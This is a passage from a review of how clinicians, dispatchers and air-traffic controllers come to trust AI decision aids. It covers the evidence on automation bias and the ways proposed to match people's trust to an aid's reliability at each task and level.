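| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert, or hidden alert, to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The alerts made no significant difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest. Dispatchers typically recognised one about 20 seconds after the alert, almost exactly when they would have without it.

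The trial could still have missed a useful effect. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. With this many calls, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the alerts prevented nearly 60 per cent of the misses. Misses were about a quarter lower with alerts (6.9 versus 9.5 per cent), a difference that could be real or due to chance. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts may have helped them when the alerts were hidden.

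### How an accurate aid can change so little

The mix of calls that the model flagged explains much of this. Fewer than 1 per cent of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so a false-alarm rate of 2.6 per cent produced more than four false alerts for every true one. Most of the true alerts were for arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Only about one alert in 80 was for a confirmed arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. A dispatcher could therefore see dozens of alerts, find each one wrong or unnecessary, and reasonably conclude that the software was of little use.

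Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances at the highest priority, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A medical director might consider this worthwhile because early resuscitation can save lives, but a dispatcher who has just heard that the patient is talking may see no reason to send an ambulance at the highest priority.

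This resembles the difference between a flow manager and a radar controller. People who see results for a whole service can know that an aid is useful when the person on the spot cannot. The director's knowledge will not change the dispatcher's decisions unless the dispatcher accepts it as a reason to act against her own impression of the call.

It is unclear whether the dispatchers distrusted the software, because the trial recorded what they did and whether they were right but did not measure their trust. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers could not tell whether it had detected something they had missed.

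Doctors with more time can also gain little from an aid that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, now several generations old, helped doctors diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

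### Alerts that clinicians answered

Clinicians in the Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington responded much more to TREWS, a machine-learning system that looks for signs of sepsis in patients' electronic records. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) examined the system's use in five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020.

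TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. It marked the patient with an icon but did not interrupt the clinician or require a response. Even so, a doctor or another clinician with similar duties recorded a judgement on 89 per cent of the alerts, 53 per cent within an hour and 73 per cent within three hours. Staff using earlier systems typically responded to 6 to 45 per cent of alerts.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the cases they evaluated, so they often responded to an alert without agreeing with it. The published totals also allow a rough comparison between the clinicians' judgements and a later classification of the patients' records.

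| Later classification | Alerts evaluated | Clinician confirmed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | About 7,600 | 71% |
| No sepsis | About 20,600 | About 25% |

Clinicians did not accept every alert, and they were much more likely to confirm the ones that later proved right. But there were so many false alerts that about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients whom the researchers later classified as not having sepsis. Some of these confirmations may reflect over-reliance. Others may reflect sensible caution or mistakes in the later classification, because experts don't agree on how to identify sepsis from records. Henry and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

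Clinicians have ignored other sepsis alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a widely used model from Epic, an electronic health records supplier. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but in only 53 per cent when researchers restricted it to data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from information that doctors entered because they already suspected sepsis. At one health system, staff acknowledged 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023. The two models differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in how often staff responded to accuracy alone, but clinicians have little reason to open alerts that mostly repeat what they already suspect.

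### Did the sepsis alerts help patients?

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because the hospitals turned TREWS on for all their emergency and inpatient units and clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. They were probably quicker to confirm the clearest cases, which they would also have treated sooner without an alert.

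An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the alerts don't change how soon patients get antibiotics. Half of the patients have obvious sepsis, for which doctors order antibiotics after one hour and confirm 90 per cent of alerts in time. The other half have subtle sepsis, for which doctors order antibiotics after four hours and confirm 30 per cent of alerts in time. Patients with confirmed alerts will then get antibiotics after an average of 1.75 hours and the others after 3.6 hours, a difference of about 1.9 hours that the alerts did not cause.

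Henry and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, symptoms and severity of illness, among other factors, which should remove part of this bias. They could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and did not record. The TREWS research was a cohort study, as the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* states, so the researchers followed patients without randomly assigning them to groups. But *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a "prospective multisite trial" that showed fewer deaths from sepsis. Two of the TREWS researchers and Johns Hopkins University have a financial interest in Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology.

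A trial in Thailand gives better evidence that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment, because it randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. According to the same review, 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent in the other group. This was a single-centre trial of a different system, so it doesn't confirm the size of the effect reported for TREWS.

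### When the advice is wrong

The dispatch trial showed that staff can make little use of good advice, while radiologists have shown the opposite problem of relying on bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

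| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures, from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better without the AI.

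The radiologists also had reason to expect more of the AI than it delivered, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. In the Beta-Binomial model, someone who starts with no view of an aid and sees it get ten out of ten right should expect it to be right about 92 per cent of the time. The later suggestions were right only 70 per cent of the time. The experiment had no group without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed. But a similar situation could arise if a tool performed well on a hospital's routine cases and the hospital then started using it for harder ones.

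Experience seems to have protected more fully against AI errors in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the scans as normal without AI, but only 23 per cent when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as normal in both conditions. With so few readers, the difference may reflect the individuals more than experience in general.

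Wrong advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at those images less, which is consistent with errors of omission.

### Trials with language models in 2025 and 2026

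Training in AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial in which doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

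*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, among 44 doctors, those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

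The trial shows that doctors who are free to ignore ChatGPT's advice, and trained to question it, still miss many of its errors. Doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so extreme time pressure can't explain the result. The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT made doctors worse overall, because it had no group without AI, and a model that made serious errors in half of all cases would be unusually bad.

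A warning about the specific case may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, with each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

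The same group received both the benchmark score and the case-specific ratings, so the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because doctors could not tell from a single accuracy figure which three recommendations to doubt.

These trials used written cases, in which the facts do not change while the doctor thinks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to the moment of care by giving doctors AI suggestions while they talked to a simulated patient, and it reports a sign of over-reliance. Suggestions this early could influence which questions a doctor asks as well as how she interprets the answers.

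### Evidence from elsewhere or experience at the bedside?

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals that used TREWS. The system had been running in all units there for about six months when the interviews began. The clinicians said they had learned how TREWS behaved by watching it with different kinds of patient. Many had also used it because a colleague or department head endorsed it, or because they had read how its developers tested it.

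Few of them understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it just checked measurements against fixed limits. This did not bother them much, and they cared more about whether the evidence applied to their own work. One emergency doctor asked about the patients used to test the system, wanting to know "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". That is a sensible condition for extending trust to a new setting, and a record of good bed forecasts would not meet it.

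In records from all five hospitals, clinicians who had recently used the TREWS alert were 22 per cent more likely to evaluate a new one within three hours, after adjustment for other factors. This is consistent with use of TREWS increasing their trust, but doesn't prove it, because a general liking for such systems could explain both the recent use and the response. Emergency department staff were also 22 per cent more likely to respond in time, perhaps because they saw more alerts or because their work kept them at the computer.

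The interviews also suggest that distrust of one system does not always carry over to another that does the same job. Before TREWS, the hospital had a simpler sepsis alert that staff found inaccurate and irritating, yet the clinicians interviewed still adopted TREWS. All 20 preferred it to the old alert. The contrast may have made TREWS look better, just as the faulty living-room lights seem to have made the other rooms look better in the smart-home experiment. However, the researchers interviewed only people who used TREWS, so they would not have heard from anyone who avoided it because of the old alert.

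Clinicians could also check TREWS's alerts at the bedside. At their request, the developers set it to raise an alert only after a sign of organ damage, so a doctor who examined the patient would usually find something to support the alert. An earlier warning might save more lives, but acting on it would mean treating a patient who does not yet look ill. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on such a warning. The clinicians mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

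Both answers would require more than a good reputation, but trials and the doctor's own experience have different weaknesses as evidence. A trial counts successes and failures across many patients, who may not be like the doctor's own. Her experience is with the right patients, but she misses some of the failures because unnecessary antibiotics, like an unnecessary turn at the radar, usually look like a success afterwards.

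## How can trust be matched to reliability at each level?

To match their trust to an aid's reliability, people need a separate record of how it performs at each level and a way to tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers have tested several ways to provide these, mostly in experiments without tight deadlines. For urgent decisions, the more promising methods are applied mostly before the decision, because a controller with a minute to act has little time to examine advice.

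### What a wrong starting belief costs

In an invented example, an aid is right 95 per cent of the time in planning and 80 per cent of the time in local decisions. An operator deciding alone is right 85 per cent of the time at both levels.

| | Planning | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 85% | 85% |
| Operator always follows the aid | 95% | 80% |

If she assumes that the aid is as good locally as in planning, she will follow it and be wrong 20 per cent of the time instead of 15. Partial carry-over can have the same effect, because following the aid looks best to her as long as she thinks it is right more than 85 per cent of the time. In the Beta-Binomial model, if her initial belief that the aid is right 95 per cent of the time has the weight of 20 observations, it takes about 40 local observations to lower her estimate to 85 per cent. People who update slowly, as most did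 in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, would need more.

Ignoring the aid at the local level would avoid the loss but waste its good advice. Suppose the aid is right 95 per cent of the time when both aircraft are in level flight and 65 per cent when one is climbing or descending, and the two kinds of conflict are equally common. If she follows the aid for the first kind and her own judgement for the second, she will be right 90 per cent of the time, better than she or the aid could do alone.

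This works only if she can tell the two kinds apart. If she puts a share $m$ of each kind in the wrong group, her accuracy in per cent is

$$90 - 15m$$

She therefore has to sort more than two thirds of the conflicts correctly to do better than she would without the aid.

### Measuring the aid's local record

The most direct remedy is to tell people how accurate the aid is for each task and level. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which labels giving this kind of information improved clinicians' calibration. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated and actual accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in individual answers did.

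People who know how accurate an AI is do not always use that information well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the AI may have been more or less accurate on the experiment's questions than in the past. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were also less likely to switch when the AI disagreed.

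Reliable local accuracy figures also require many cases. Estimating an accuracy of around 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 250 checked pieces of advice. Separate figures for level and climbing aircraft require more cases.

An employer can collect these cases in a silent trial, in which the aid runs on live data but staff don't see its advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital system whose output was at first hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. The researchers later reviewed the output and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

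A silent trial can measure the aid's accuracy without exposing anyone to its mistakes, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't directly show how the aid would change clinicians' decisions. Methods for silent trials also vary widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that clear guidance is lacking.

At the radar, advice is harder to score than an X-ray reading. Once the controller has turned one aircraft, nobody can observe what the aid's turn would have done, so researchers would have to simulate it. Counting how often the aid agrees with the controller is a poor substitute. If there are only two possible answers, and the aid and controller make unrelated errors, an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with a controller who is right 85 per cent of the time in only 71 per cent of cases. agreement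 would therefore understate the aid's accuracy by 9 percentage points.

### Preparing people before the event

Practice that includes failures and gives an operator a chance to take over can show her what an aid's mistakes look like, which an accuracy figure doesn't. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and compares soldiers who work with AI to dog handlers. A handler can't see how a dog reaches its decisions, but learns through long training when it is likely to misbehave. Wood's argument is philosophical and doesn't test training. Wood also says that turning familiarity into good predictions requires some technical knowledge.

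People who have seen only an aid's successes can become careless. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot system in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A year of smooth planning with an aid could have a similar effect on a supervisor who moves to the radar.

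The best experimental support for teaching people when an aid is reliable is the small traffic-flow study by Woroch and colleagues, in which training helped busy participants. If an aid rarely fails, trainees will see hardly any failures unless trainers stage them more often than they really happen. Staging extra failures may lead trainees to expect too many at work, so trainers should also tell them the true rate.

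Explanations probably belong in training too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

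In training, a controller has time to compare an explanation with the traffic and find where the aid's reasoning fails. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared explanations given in training with explanations given during the event. General knowledge of the aid also has limits, since a controller may know that the aid depends on a wind forecast without realising that today's forecast is out of date.

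### Support while the decision is open

Controllers in the TAPAS trials preferred seeing the effect of a solution over reading how the system had reached it. Experiments give this preference some support. Researchers often distinguish three levels of transparency: the automation's proposal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome of accepting it. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, greater transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, mostly without slowing them down. Some studies found no benefit, or found that people agreed with the automation too readily.

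In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues used a simulation of uncrewed vehicles to vary separately how much information people received and whether they received a recommendation. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help more without one. More information also made people faster and raised their trust.

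A controller can quickly compare a picture of the expected gap between two aircraft with the gap she wants. But the picture and the recommendation usually come from the same model, so if an outdated wind forecast makes the recommended turn unsafe, the picture may still show a comfortable gap.

Cognitive forcing interrupts automatic acceptance of AI advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. It also notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. However, three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged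 the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Forcing also takes time. When Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure, showing the advice first was significantly faster than making them answer first. Suppose a wrong turn again loses 100 points, the local aid is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and deciding first takes 10 extra seconds. By the earlier rule for checking, forcing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5 per cent of the aid's errors when each second loses 0.1 points, or more than half of them when each second loses 1 point. These figures assume that forcing never leads her to reject good advice.

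A controller also can't form her own plan for a conflict she hasn't noticed. The tool could alert her immediately and delay only the recommended turn, but even that delay makes sense only while the aircraft are still far apart.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing an AI's confidence helps people tell strong advice from weak. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but confidence information did not. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers, although the paper also cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis.

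The displayed confidence must also be accurate at the local level. When the aid displays 90 per cent confidence, it should be correct about nine times in ten. Many neural networks do not meet this standard, and a network that meets it for planning forecasts may be overconfident when used for aircraft separation.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

People can also misuse accurate confidence figures because they overrate their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing GPT-4o's probability for each one, which the researchers had corrected to match how often such statements were true.

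In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers estimated $V(x)$, the chance that a person judges correctly after the AI gives a probability $x$ that the statement is true. An AI that decides alone is right with probability $x$ if it answers "true" and $1-x$ if it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone when

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x)$$

When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their own judgement helped. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, people did worse than if they had copied it, because they gave its predictions too little weight. New participants then tried five policies.

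| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three AI signals | 72.5% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent. The best policies therefore used both people and AI, but showing people the AI's assessments of the uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

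Participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the tendency to give too little weight to the AI's information itself would have added only 0.1. More information about the AI's reliability might therefore have helped these people less than feedback on their own reliability.

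An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. An employer should therefore measure both the controllers' accuracy and the aid's before deciding whether to correct controllers' confidence in themselves or their trust in the aid.

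The best policy does not suit decisions in which a person must keep authority, because the AI decides the cases it is confident about. It is also less cautious than it sounds, as the AI could count as confident when only 70 per cent sure. That was enough because people did even worse on those statements. In the controller's example, the AI would have to be more than 85 per cent sure to beat her, and protecting aircraft from collisions would require far more certainty. The policy also counts all errors equally and does not account for the loss of skill that controllers fear.

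Among policies that leave every decision to people, showing them the AI's assessment worked best, though it scored 2.6 points below the best policy overall. Three signals, like those of a traffic light, worked as well as exact probabilities, which is useful for someone with only seconds to read them. But the fact-checkers took about 47 seconds per statement and had no deadline.

A milder version could leave every decision to the controller. She may not have time to sort conflicts by how reliable the tool is on each kind, so the tool would recommend a turn only when its local record for that kind is strong, and otherwise show just the conflict. This is untested, and if she stopped checking the recommendations, the AI would in effect be deciding those cases.

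### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose keeping trust "good enough" for the task at hand in teams of people and robots that work in dangerous places, such as search and rescue teams. They call this approach trust satisficing. By contrast, much research focuses on how to repair trust after a robot fails.

During a mission, the system would estimate people's trust in a robot from their behaviour and compare it with the trust the next task requires. If people trusted the robot too little, it could explain itself or apologise. The team could also reduce the trust required by giving a person more control. For example, a slow robot might map an empty building alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close human control. If people trusted a robot too much, the system could warn them about the robot's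 limits.

This approach allows for the possibility that trust that is enough for planning may be too little for an urgent decision. Instead of persuading controllers to trust an aid, an employer can let it flag conflicts without recommending turns until it has a good local record, so that less depends on their trust.

But people can trust an aid enough to cooperate with it and still trust it more than it deserves. In the example above, a controller who trusts the aid enough to follow it in local decisions becomes less accurate. Webb and Hunt acknowledge the danger of over-trust, but most of their methods are for building or repairing trust. A robot that apologises, for example, may win back trust without becoming more reliable. A safer rule would also set an upper limit on trust, based on the aid's reliability at that task.

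Trust is also hard to measure. Webb and Hunt treat quick decisions and few interventions as possible signs of trust, but time pressure can produce both. They also suggest tracking how closely a person's movements synchronize with a robot's. In their study of 22 people, this synchrony correlated with changes in trust, but only for the robot that each person used most. Handing control back to a person can also fail at the local level, because they may get it when they have the least time to use it.

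### When an update changes the aid

A record describes the version of the aid that produced it. An update can change how often the aid is wrong and in which situations. For example, an update could raise the aid's average local accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent but make it worse at conflicts between aircraft in level flight.

| | Level flight | Climbing or descending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid before the update | 95% | 65% | 80% |
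| Aid after the update | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Controller alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Before the update, a controller who had learned to follow the aid only for level flight was right 90 per cent of the time. If she keeps to that rule, she will now be right 80 per cent of the time, although the aid has improved. Her trust was well matched to the old version, and she may see nothing on her screen to indicate that her trust no longer fits.

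Users often learn little about such changes. Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla drivers can receive new software with written notes but no test of whether they understand it. They also describe MCAS, conventional software that Boeing added to the 737 Max to help keep it stable. Boeing did not explain MCAS well to pilots, and in two crashes that killed 346 people, the pilots did not respond as the company had assumed.

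An update can also change which cases people should handle. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web access would cut the share of statements best left to people from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. Their estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

Employers can test each new version without showing staff its advice, then tell them which kinds of advice have become better or worse before they start using it. A controller who gets one piece of advice per shift would need about 250 shifts to see enough cases for a reliable figure. Running the new version on recorded traffic could supply that many cases before she uses it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.
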